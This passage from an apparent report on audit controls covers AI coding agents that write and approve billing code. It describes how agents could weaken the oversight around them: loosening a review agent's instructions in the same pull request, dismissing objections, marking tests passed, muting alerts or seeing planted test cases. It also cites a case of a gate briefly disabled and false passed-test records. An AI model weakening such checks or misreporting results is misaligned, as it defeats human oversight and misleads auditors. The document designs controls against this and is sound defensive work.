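A stronger safeguard is to make approvers prove who they are each time. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes an option that makes people sign in again before they approve. An older GitLab page links the password version of this option to Part 11, the US federal rules on electronic signatures that drug makers follow. An agent with only an access token should fail this step, but one that controls a developer's browser might pass it with a saved password. A physical security key that the reviewer has to touch would be harder for an agent to use.

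### A code owner who is a person

On GitHub, a company can list the owners of each part of its code in a file called CODEOWNERS. If the company also requires their review, nobody can merge a change to an owned file until an owner approves it. Agents can still comment, but their approvals do not satisfy this requirement if every owner is a person. Anthropic recommends this arrangement to companies that use Claude, because GitHub can count a bot's approval when a company requires only a certain number of approvals.

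Small mistakes in the file can defeat the rule. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how the platform reads it:

- The last matching line decides. A general line for configuration files, placed below the billing line, could give the price tables to another team.
- Any one owner is enough. If billing engineers and revenue accountants share a line, an engineer can approve an accounting change alone.
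- Anyone with write access can approve changes to a file without an owner, and that could include an agent.
- The platform skips lines with invalid syntax and does not assign owners who lack write access.
- The file itself needs an owner. Otherwise an agent could propose deleting the billing line and a second agent could approve the deletion.

GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for changes to chosen files across all of a company's repositories. The company that sells card terminals could use it to require both an engineer and a revenue accountant to approve changes to its allocation code.

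An auditor can match the ownership patterns against a full list of the billing files to find any without a human owner. The auditor also needs to check team membership, because adding an agent's account to the owning team would let the agent approve changes as an owner.

### The latest push and the person who asked

The approval also has to cover the code that goes live. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two settings for this, which a company can use together. One dismisses approvals when new code alters the proposed change. The other requires that someone other than the person who made the latest push approve it. This stops a reviewer from adding her own code and then supplying the only approval, but it leaves older approvals in place. GitHub considers dismissal safer where someone might slip unapproved content into an approved pull request.

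Giving an agent its own account can let a developer approve a change she requested. When the agent works through her account, the platform treats her as the author and does not count her approval. When the agent opens the pull request from its own account, she appears to be an independent reviewer.

If a developer asks GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, to create a pull request, GitHub lets her approve it but does not count her approval toward the required number. A company that uses other agents may have to enforce this rule itself, by recording who started each session and blocking that person's approval.

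GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that "another reviewer" must approve, which may not guarantee a second person. According to *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026), Copilot's review agent now covers pull requests opened by Copilot's coding agent, and administrators can let the review agent's approvals count. The company therefore also needs human code owners.

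### Two trusted persons

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary specification for protecting software against tampering. At the highest level of its *Source* requirements, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Either one uploads the change and another reviews it, or two review it. Manji cites these requirements as a working draft, but SLSA (2025) had already announced a version that includes them.

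Read literally, the requirement calls for two human reviewers when an agent uploads a change from its own account. A company might argue that the person directing the agent is the real uploader, so one other reviewer is enough. On either reading, one person operating two agents does not meet the requirement.

SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates third-party components, provided that no one person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that follows one developer's instructions is unlikely to qualify.

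SLSA also requires controls to operate continuously. If a control lapses, the organisation can claim it again only from a later revision, so Bashi AI would have had to restart its claim after a script removed the approval requirement for ten seconds. Financial auditors could apply the same rule, but SLSA is not binding under SOX. SLSA also recommends only that reviews cover at least security, so two people could satisfy it without considering the accounting.

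### Settings that only people can change

GitHub's branch rules do not apply to administrators by default. The company has to extend the rules to administrators and keep agents out of every role that can edit or bypass the rules.

An agent with ordinary write access may also be able to remove a person's objection or report a false test result. If a reviewer asks for corrections and then becomes unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss her objection unless the company restricts who may do so. Any account with write access can also mark a required test as passed unless the company specifies which application must report the result.

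According to GitHub, when Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. An authoring agent could therefore use a single pull request to loosen the instructions and make a change they would have blocked. If people own the instruction files, that pull request cannot merge without a person's approval.

Pipeline files need human owners for a similar reason. By default, GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on code from Copilot until a person gives permission. Only a repository administrator can remove this step, and GitHub warns that doing so may give unreviewed code write access or expose secrets such as passwords.

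An auditor could try each of these actions from an agent's account in a test repository. The auditor would also want a settings history that agents cannot edit.

### Which changes need a person?

A company can reduce its reviewers' workload by sorting its code by risk, requiring human approval for code that affects financial reporting and automating approval for the rest.

The Claude Code team requires human approval for some parts of its code and took more than six months to hand more of its product's outer layers to automated review. The team began with human review of everything and removed it for particular files once the automated reviewer seemed to catch every issue there, according to two team members in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a test set, which it also uses to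 check new models.

The gradual approach would suit a billing system, but the test set would need a different source. A wrong revenue allocation may never cause an incident, so accountants would have to review a sample of changes and compare their findings with the agent's. They would need a large sample, because an agent that catches all of 59 known errors could still miss about 5 percent of all such errors.

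To draw the line, the company can follow the auditor's path from the significant accounts to the programs and data that determine them. The terminal company might arrive at these tiers:

| Code or data | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Discount allocation and rebate rules | A billing engineer and a revenue accountant |
| The totals check and the expected results in billing tests | A billing engineer and a revenue accountant |
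| Price tables | A revenue accountant |
| The pipeline, ownership file and agents' instructions | A platform engineer who does not operate the agents |
| Invoice layouts and the marketing website | A review agent |
| Anything not yet classified | A person |

File location should determine a change's approval tier, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. If a pull request touches both billing rules and invoice layouts, the code-owner rule still requires human approval. Moving a file to the automated tier should require it too.

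The company also has to justify to its auditor where it draws the line. For each group of files in the automated tier, it could record why there is only a remote possibility that a change to those files would cause a material misstatement. The auditor could then check a sample of automatically approved changes for any effect on revenue.

### Shared libraries that cross the line

Some code serves both tiers. Suppose the billing system and the marketing website use the same library to count the months between two dates. The website team wants a trial that starts and ends in December to display as one month, so an agent changes the library to count both the first and the last month. A review agent approves the change because it looks like a display fix.

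The billing system uses that function to calculate support revenue. Each bundle has $720 of support revenue spread over 12 months, or $60 a month. For a bundle delivered on December 1, the system used to count one month by the end of the year, but with a faulty version of the function it counts two. If the company delivered 100,000 bundles that day, it would record $6 million too much revenue for the year, which is above its $5 million materiality level.

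A list based only on the billing folder would miss the library. The company has to list everything the billing program uses when it runs, including code in other repositories, and choose how to control it:

- **Human approval for the whole library.** This is simple, but people then review many changes that affect only the website.
- **A fixed version for billing.** Billing keeps using the old version until a person approves the new one. The website can change daily, but billing may wait longer for useful repairs.
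- **A separate financial library.** The company moves the date and rounding functions that billing needs into a library that people own.

A fixed version often seems the best compromise, because a change made elsewhere then becomes an ordinary billing change that a person must approve. The auditor would check that the live billing program uses the approved version and that the pipeline cannot fetch a newer one automatically.

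### What an approval should assert

An approval without a comment reveals little about the review behind it. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7 percent of pull requests without a comment.

A summary by the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, warns that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether a review control is effective. Auditors typically look for the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences. These remarks concern reviews of financial information but apply equally well to code approvals.

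A company should define an approval as a few statements that a reviewer can honestly make. If it claimed that reviewers read every line, each partial reading would be a deviation. Under Anthropic's guidance, people judge the intent and risk of a change, while agents search the code for faults. For revenue code, the reviewer should also confirm the test results and compare the change with something outside the code, since both engineers at Bashi AI found such comparisons the most useful part of review.

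| The reviewer states | In the bundle example | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finance asked for this treatment of the $240 discount | Read finance's request |
| Risk | A wrong split could move $5.5 million between years | Recalculate from expected sales |
| Test results | The tests passed on this revision, and the author did not edit the expected results | Read the test log and the file history |
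| An outside check | A calculation under the accounting rule gives $240 for the terminal and $720 for support | Repeat the calculation |

The outside check would have stopped the faulty change, because the agent's code gives $300 and $660. The check also doesn't require the reviewer to understand every line.

The decision record can consist of these statements, the reviewer's name, the exact revision and any agent findings the reviewer relied on. Manji argues that a record an agent can write is not independent evidence, so the reviewer should submit the decision record through the protected approval channel. An agent may draft the text, but the reviewer should do the outside check herself. If she wants a correction before approving, she should request changes, because the gate treats a conditional approval as a full one.

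Reviewers could paste the same four sentences into every approval, although a figure calculated for a particular change is harder to reuse than "looks good to me". To detect this, an auditor could look for repeated wording and ask a reviewer to redo a calculation.

### Can people keep pace?

The main objection to human approval, raised by Monperrus, is that people cannot keep pace and will approve changes without looking. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write most new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes.

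The objection is convincing if a person must approve every change, but weaker if people decide only on changes that affect the accounts. Suppose 400 of the terminal company's 4,000 changes a year affect the accounts, and each takes 30 minutes to judge. Reviewers would then need 200 hours a year. If agents raise the total to 40,000 changes and the share stays at a tenth, reviewers would need 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. It would be better to divide that work among several people, since few can review code well all day.

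Reviewers could also make fewer, larger decisions. For example, one pull request for the bundle offer could include the new allocation, its tests and its price table. But grouping changes only for convenience may make careful review less likely. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved a combined change of 1,325 lines across 56 files, and no one can tell from the record how closely the engineer read it.

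Another option is for a person to approve the specification before an agent writes the code. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose a version of this for outside contributions. People first decide whether to accept the purpose and knowledge behind a change. The project's own agent then writes the code, and people separately decide whether to merge it.

At the terminal company, a revenue accountant could approve the allocation rule along with worked examples, which the company would turn into tests that only accountants may change. The agent's version would fail these tests immediately. But code can pass the tests and still mishandle a cancelled order, so someone would also have to approve the finished change. Zhang and Sun keep this second approval too. They tried their method only in a simulation with seven past pull requests, do not claim that it has reduced reviewers'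 work, and consider it too burdensome for small repairs.

The company can also limit how many changes each reviewer receives. A reviewer who has three hours a day and needs 30 minutes per change can decide on six a day, so the seventh should wait or go to another qualified person. Zhang and Sun mention platform controls that limit how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once. A company's own agents often have write access, so the company would need a separate limit for them.

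A limit makes the shortage of reviewers visible, but it also gives staff a reason to avoid the queue. They might label ordinary work an emergency or put a billing rule in a folder where an agent can approve changes. An auditor could compare the length of the queue with the number of emergency changes and reclassified files. If all three rise together before a product launch, some of those changes may have skipped a human decision they needed.

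## Which compensating controls can work when no person reviews each change?

The control most likely to satisfy an auditor is an independent recalculation of the financial results, run by people outside the team that operates the agents. It can catch a material error whatever made the code wrong. Most other controls check that the company followed its own change process or limit the damage from a bad change. They make the process more trustworthy, but nearly all of them could miss an incorrect revenue rule.

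Several software companies that let AI approve changes, mostly to code they considered low-risk, report few or no problems. None says how an auditor treated those approvals in an audit of internal control over financial reporting.

### The small-company precedent

AS 2201 already allows for companies that cannot fully separate duties. In a note on testing a control's design, the PCAOB describes a company that relies on alternative controls because it has so few accounting staff, and tells the auditor to evaluate whether those controls are effective. The PCAOB (2009) later published staff guidance on applying the standard to smaller companies.

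COSO lists four things that managers of small companies can do instead, and each has a rough equivalent in software.

| What managers can do | Nearest equivalent for code changes |
|---|---|
| Read reports of detailed transactions regularly | Check the approval record of every change |
| Examine the documents behind selected transactions | Review a sample of changes after deployment |
| Count stock and equipment, and compare the count with the records | Compare the programs in production with the approved revisions |
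| Review or redo reconciliations | Recalculate revenue independently |

A large company that chooses automation can find some support in COSO and AS 2201. COSO calls segregation of duties a means of reducing risk, "not an end in itself". It generally expects companies to use alternatives where segregation is "not practical", and this expectation is not limited to small companies. Under AS 2201, auditors select controls by whether they address the risk of misstatement, regardless of whether a control is labelled preventive or detective.

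But a company that could pay reviewers and would rather move faster can't easily argue that review is "not practical". At the company that sells card terminals, people would need about 200 hours a year to review the 400 changes that affect the accounts. The company has a much better argument that reviewing the other 3,600 changes is not practical.

Small companies also have some advantages over large ones. COSO points out that a founder often understands the business well enough to know what to expect in a report. Many small companies also buy packaged software that their staff cannot alter, which reduces the need for change controls. The terminal company lacks this second advantage because it writes its own billing code and changes it every day.

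Under this precedent, an auditor can therefore accept a different design, but the design must still meet the same standard. There is no deficiency if it achieves the same objective as a second reviewer. A design that only limits the harm is a compensating control, and the auditor still has to grade the deficiency's severity.

### Did every live change pass the gate?

Matching production to approved revisions shows whether anything went live without approval. The terminal company could give this job to a small controls team in finance that does not operate the agents and has its own read-only access to the servers. Each night, the team's program would:

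1. Take a fingerprint of every billing program in production. This is a short code, calculated from a file's contents, that changes if the file does.
2. Look up which code revision produced that fingerprint.
3. Find the pull request and approval behind that revision and behind every other revision since the last match.
4. List whatever it cannot match, for a named person to investigate.

The list and the explanations of its exceptions are the evidence. In step 3, comparing revision identifiers is not always enough, because many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one new revision. The approval is then recorded against a different revision from the one in the main code, so the program has to trace the pull request.

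Manji similarly compared the merged pull requests at Bashi AI with the history of the main and production branches. He found that seven commits had reached the main branch directly, all in the repository's first two days. He did not check the programs on the servers, so he would not have found a file that someone had edited in production.

Matching program files also misses direct edits to the price database. The team would need a similar comparison for the price tables.

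The controls team can also use Manji's method to recompute the merge gate for all merges. If agents may approve some changes, the program also has to check whether the changed files were in a tier that agents may approve and whether an authorised version of the review agent examined the final revision. Manji recommends reporting each branch separately, since one figure for a whole repository can hide an unprotected branch. Bashi AI had run the check only once, and he accepts that the evidence would be stronger if an engineer reran it.

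Neither check tests whether an approval was sensible. The change that moved the whole bundle discount onto support would pass both.

### Reading a sample after deployment

People can judge whether approvals were sensible by reviewing some changes after they go live. A random sample would waste most of that effort on changes to website text, so the company should weight the sample toward riskier changes. Suppose the terminal company now makes 1,000 changes a month, and an engineer and a revenue accountant have time to review 44 of them.

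| Type of change | Changes in the month | Reviewed | Chance of reviewing a given bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rules | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Shared libraries and the pipeline | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Everything else | 800 | 8 | 1% |

If the reviewers spread the same 44 reviews evenly, each bad change would have a 4.4 percent chance of review. The controls team should draw the sample at random within each group, and only after deployment, so that neither developers nor agents can predict which changes will be reviewed. The reviewers then keep the selection list and their calculations as evidence.

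To estimate the total number of bad changes in the month, the team has to reverse the weighting. Each bad revenue change in the sample counts as about two, and each bad change from the last group counts as about 100, though an estimate based on eight reviews is very rough.

Even a heavily weighted sample that covers 20 of the 40 revenue changes has a 50 percent chance of missing the one that matters. Reviewing the other 20 would take about ten more hours a month at half an hour each, so the company might as well review all 40. If reviewers finish before finance closes the month, they can correct an error before it reaches the reported figures.

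Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data, lets an AI reviewer give the only approval for low-risk changes. North (2026) says in *Review is the bottleneck now* that Rewind's quarterly checks include reading a sample of the reviewer's comments. This could reveal that the comments are getting worse, but someone also has to examine the code, because the comments won't show defects that the AI missed.

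### Recalculating the revenue

An independent recalculation checks a system's results without examining its code. For each new offer, a revenue accountant at the terminal company decides how to allocate the discount and enters the rule in a small program that finance owns. Every night the program takes orders from the sales system and deliveries from the warehouse, calculates what revenue should be, and compares the answer with what the billing system posted. An accountant investigates any difference too large to be a rounding difference.

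The first bundle delivery would reveal the error, because billing would allocate $300 to the terminal and finance's program would allocate $240. This comparison is also far more precise than the monthly comparison of total revenue, which has to allow for normal swings in sales. If the company sells 400,000 bundles a year and finance ignores differences of up to one cent per bundle, the largest error that could go unnoticed this way is $4,000 a year, far below the materiality threshold of $5 million.

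The control also produces good evidence. Finance can keep the inputs, the program version, the list of differences and the name of the person who resolved each one. An auditor can then repeat the whole calculation.

A recalculation still fails in some cases:

- **Shared inputs.** If the sales system drops an order, both programs omit it. Finance has to compare the number of bundles with the warehouse's own count.
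- **A wrong rule.** If the accountant misjudges the allocation, both programs may agree on the wrong answer.
- **A shared author.** If one agent writes both programs from the same misreading of "$240 off support", the comparison finds nothing.

*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, by the advisory firm Uniqus, recommends rules and reconciliations for whatever can be calculated, and a sufficiently precise independent review for judgement. At the terminal company, the judgement is how to treat each new offer. A company with a dozen new offers a year would need a dozen such decisions, however many times agents rewrite the billing code.

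### Watching the gate and keeping the records

To detect a weakened merge gate, the code platform alerts the controls team whenever an account changes the approval rules, the code-ownership file, the list of people who may bypass the gate, or the review agent's instructions. Someone on the team then finds out who made the change and why, and has a person review anything that merged in the meantime.

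The platform has to send the alert as soon as the settings change. An hourly check would almost certainly have missed the ten seconds when Bashi AI's gate required no approvals.

The alert also should not depend on the agent it watches. The developer kurtextrem describes a setup in which an automation approves low-risk pull requests and GitHub notifies the team directly whenever one merges, so the automation does not control the notice. An alert can still fail silently or go unread, so the controls team could loosen a rule in a test repository every month and see whether anyone responds.

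All these controls depend on records that agents cannot alter. The company can copy each event from the platform within seconds to storage run by a different administrator, where nobody can edit or delete entries before a set date. It can also add a fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. The company has to keep the records until the audit is over, and Claude Code's 30 days of transcripts would not last that long.

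Records need to come from the system that ran the test or accepted the merge, not from an agent's description of what happened. Tamper-proof storage prevents later edits but doesn't make a record true, so it would have preserved Bashi AI's four false records of passed tests.

COSO gives a modest precedent for using logs this way. In one of its examples, a company cannot remove a conflict in someone's access rights, so it logs and monitors the conflicting activities instead. The monitoring is essential because problems recorded in a log go undetected if nobody reads it.

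### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a few customers first, watches the results, and then expands or withdraws it. The platform team usually runs the release, and the deployment log records each stage. Honeycomb's incidents rose with its number of changes, and it now aims to make each failure easy to contain rather than to keep the number of incidents from rising.

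If the faulty bundle change first reached 1 percent of 100,000 deliveries, it would overstate the month's revenue by $55,000 instead of $5.5 million, provided someone noticed the error before the rollout expanded. But release systems typically monitor for crashes, slow pages and failed payments, and the bundle change causes none of these.

Vercel, which hosts websites, set measurable limits of this kind before it let low-risk changes skip human review. It would stop the experiment if more than 5.1 percent of changes had to be reverted or if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). Those limits are reasonable for a website, but a billing system could stay well within them and still misstate revenue all year.

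For billing changes, the company could run the old and new versions on the same orders and compare the revenue each calculates. Before the release, finance would write down the difference it expects. A change to an invoice layout should produce none, so any difference would stop the release. A new offer has no old result to compare with, so finance would have to supply worked examples.

A rollback restores the old program but leaves the new program's entries in the accounts. Finance has to identify the 1,000 affected bundles and correct them, preferably before it closes the month.

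### Measuring a review agent with planted defects

If an agent's approval is part of the control, the company needs to know how often the agent misses a serious defect. It can test this by planting defects and counting how many the agent catches. Live results aren't enough because they leave out the defects that everyone missed.

1. Engineers and accountants who do not operate the agent write, say, 100 changes with a known serious defect and several hundred sound ones.
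2. They submit all of them in a copy of the repository that cannot deploy to production.
3. The agent reviews them with the same model, instructions and tools that it uses on live changes.
4. The testers count a defect as caught only if the agent blocks the change for the right reason.
5. They also count how many sound changes it blocks, because an agent that rejected everything would score 100 percent.

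Suppose the agent catches 90 of the 100 defects. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 82 to 95 percent. If the company makes 1,000 changes a month and 2 percent have a serious defect, 20 serious defects reach the agent each month.

| True catch rate | Defects missed per month | Defects missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 12 |
| 90% | 2 | 24 |
| 82% | 3.6 | 43 |

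If the agent caught 90 percent of defects, it would catch all 20 in only about one month in eight. Few of the defects it missed would be material, but an auditor could not assume that none was.

The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. The agent might catch 84 of 85 programming errors but only 6 of 15 accounting errors, which is also 90 of 100. For revenue code, the relevant catch rate would then be 40 percent, with an interval from about 16 to 68 percent. The company should therefore plant enough accounting errors to measure their catch rate separately.

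Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. The person who plants a defect has to think of it first, so it tends to be a known kind of mistake in a few changed lines. Real defects are often omissions, or correct code that implements a misread request. If the authoring and review agents share blind spots, the reviewer is likely to miss the same defects the author missed, and defects planted by a person will not reproduce that overlap.

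The company can make the test more realistic with defects from its own history, such as errors that finance found at month-end. It can also give old requests to the authoring agent again, have accountants identify the wrong versions, and use those as test cases. In *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, describes trying its review agent on past pull requests and finding that one seemingly harmless text change contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code. Such a replay can find real errors, but the company can't use it to count those that both the agent and the people missed.

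An AI reviewer's rate of agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of how many defects it catches. Rewind required 90 percent agreement before it let its AI reviewer approve changes, and North reports about 99 percent agreement on approved changes that a person also reviewed. But if 2 percent of those changes were defective and the people missed every defect, agreement would have been 100 percent.

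The result applies only to the version of the agent that the company tested. Rewind lists 13 ways its system could fail, including a model upgrade that quietly worsens the reviewer's judgement. Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, treats a change of model as a material change to its approval policy (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). Uniqus warns that prompts, tools and data sources may also change without a managed release, so changes to them are also reasons to repeat the test.

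A repeat test has to be fairly large to detect a modest decline. Suppose a new model catches 85 of the same 100 defects, down from 90. It misses eight that the old model caught and catches three that the old model missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time. The testers should read the eight new misses. If most are revenue errors, the company has a good reason to keep the old model, even though the overall decline could be due to chance.

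The team also needs to prevent agents and their operators from reading the test cases, and to replace some of the cases each time. Otherwise the operators may adjust the agent's instructions until it passes the test, perhaps without meaning to.

### Judging the set for the billing system

Suppose the terminal company adopts all these controls and lets a review agent approve every billing change. The PCAOB distinguishes controls precise enough to catch a misstatement on their own from those that monitor other controls. An auditor might sort the company's controls as follows, though no standard classifies them.

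| Control | Likely judgement | How it fails if agents also run it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent recalculation of revenue | Precise enough | One agent puts the same error in both programs |
| Old and new versions run on the same orders | Precise for changes to existing calculations | An agent supplies the expected difference |
| Human review of all revenue changes before month-end | Possibly precise, depending on the reviewers | An agent writes the review and a person signs it |
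| Human review of a sample | Monitors the review agent | An agent chooses the sample |
| Planted defects | Monitors the review agent | An agent sees the test cases beforehand |
| Matching production to approved revisions | Monitors the route to production | An agent edits the list of approved revisions |
| Recomputed merge gate | Monitors the gate | A faulty script reports failures as passes |
| Alerts on the gate | Monitors the gate | An agent mutes the alert |
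| Protected logs | Support the other controls | An agent writes the entries |

An agent can safely draft the matching program or summarise the exceptions, as long as a person approves the program and agents cannot change it afterwards. The control fails if the agents it checks can alter its rules, inputs or results.

The auditor would rely mainly on the recalculation because it is the only control almost certain to find the faulty bundle change, and it does so on the first night. The review agent, by contrast, approves the change because the totals add up. The recomputed gate passes it because the approval covers the final revision, and the match with production finds no discrepancy. Nobody touched the gate, so there is no alert. The sample has a 50 percent chance of including the change.

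If the recalculation works, the auditor may not need to test other controls over that risk. That would help a lot if the company's merge gate is weak. But the recalculation is also software, so the company still needs people to approve changes to it, as well as to the allocation rules and the settings of the other checks. These should change far less often than the billing code, and their owners should not be the people who run the agents.

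The recalculation also covers only what finance has built into it. If it includes bundles but not customer rebates, the change that removed the $8 million rebate deduction would go unnoticed. Every significant account that depends on agent-written code needs its own check. For the terminal company, building and maintaining these checks could well take more than the 200 hours a year people would need to review 400 changes. Recalculation makes more sense at 40,000 changes, because the work it requires depends mostly on the number of accounting rules and much less on how often the code changes.

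Fraud is another reason to keep people involved. An employee who controls the agents cannot easily falsify revenue if a separate team recalculates it. A finance chief who controls both the employee's team and the one that checks the revenue could, so the audit committee may need to receive the exceptions directly.

### Companies that stopped reviewing every change

Five companies have described in some detail how they let AI approve changes. Intercom says more than 19 percent of its pull requests merge with no human reviewer. At Vercel, the share is 58 percent in one large repository. Rewind's AI reviewer approves about 40 percent. At Customer.io, which sells marketing software, the share is above 60 percent, according to Bates in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Ona gives no share but says the typical wait for a first approval fell from almost three hours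 to under four minutes.

All five restrict what AI may approve. Vercel uses a model to label each change as high or low risk. High-risk changes, including those to payments and data integrity, go to a person, while low-risk changes merge without human review. Vercel's system therefore approves a change because it seems unlikely to do much harm, not because an agent has looked for defects and found none.

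This control therefore depends on the risk label being correct. Vercel's classifier marked 93 percent of data-integrity changes as high-risk, so about 7 percent could have gone through without human review. The classifier defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. It might find none in a faulty date function in a shared library, like the one that could inflate the terminal company's support revenue.

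Ona classes a change as low-risk if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and does not touch database structure, infrastructure, login and access rules, audit logs or the definitions of messages between programs. None of these six criteria concerns accounting, and the bundle change, which is a dozen lines of arithmetic, would meet them all.

The reported results are good. Vercel let 671 low-risk changes skip review and reverted none, so the true revert rate is probably below 0.6 percent. Bates reports more than 500 AI-approved changes over three months without a production incident. North also reports no incidents or reverts, but after only about two weeks.

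These figures leave out faults that the companies did not notice and so did not revert. Vercel's comparison group was 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed anyway, two of which were reverted. The group was not chosen at random, and engineers may have asked for review when they felt less sure of a change. Intercom reports that it reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written back-end code, compared with 5.39 percent of human-written code. These rates differ by who wrote the code, so they do not show whether AI approval is safer than human approval.

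The companies make a stronger case when they describe the human review they replaced. At Vercel, 52 percent of approvals had no comment. In its experiment, the only rollback that involved an incident followed a change that the classifier had marked as high-risk and a person had approved. Vercel also found that once reviewers had fewer changes to read, they raised security concerns on 27.2 percent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 percent.

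### What have auditors accepted?

Intercom comes closest to an answer. It says it involved its auditor, Schellman, before expanding AI approval, and worked with the firm to confirm that its process and evidence met the requirements of SOC 2 and several other frameworks. Intercom does not describe what Schellman tested or whether the auditor set any conditions.

Intercom also says that an auditor expects the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved a change. That seems too simple, because the auditor would also want to know which model and instructions the AI used and how often it misses defects.

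At Ona, a person always merges, and the company treats the merge as the approval event for SOC 2. Rewind requires a person to merge any change that an agent wrote, and North maps this rule to separation of duties under SOC 2's change-management criterion. But the person who merges may be the developer who asked for the change. Stark says engineers at Ona now merge at once because the work is still fresh in their minds, which suggests that they are often merging changes they requested. In that case, the merge would record who was accountable but would not provide a second person's judgement.

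Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a consistent, documented change process and do not specifically require review by a colleague. This is a fair reading of SOC 2. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system and co-wrote the article. The company says it remained compliant throughout, but the article does not name an auditor.

Rewind prepared the most for an audit. Its compliance lead was involved from the start, and the company wrote two documents for auditors. One links each requirement to a mechanism and its evidence, and the other assesses the 13 possible failures. Rewind itself rated all 13 as low or minimal risk after its safeguards, and North reports no audit result.

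None of the five accounts mentions the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and an auditor's acceptance of AI approval for SOC 2 would not show that it is acceptable for financial reporting. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, posted on a forum run by the compliance software vendor Vanta, RK asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver and what evidence the auditor had required. The companies' accounts do not state what evidence an auditor required.
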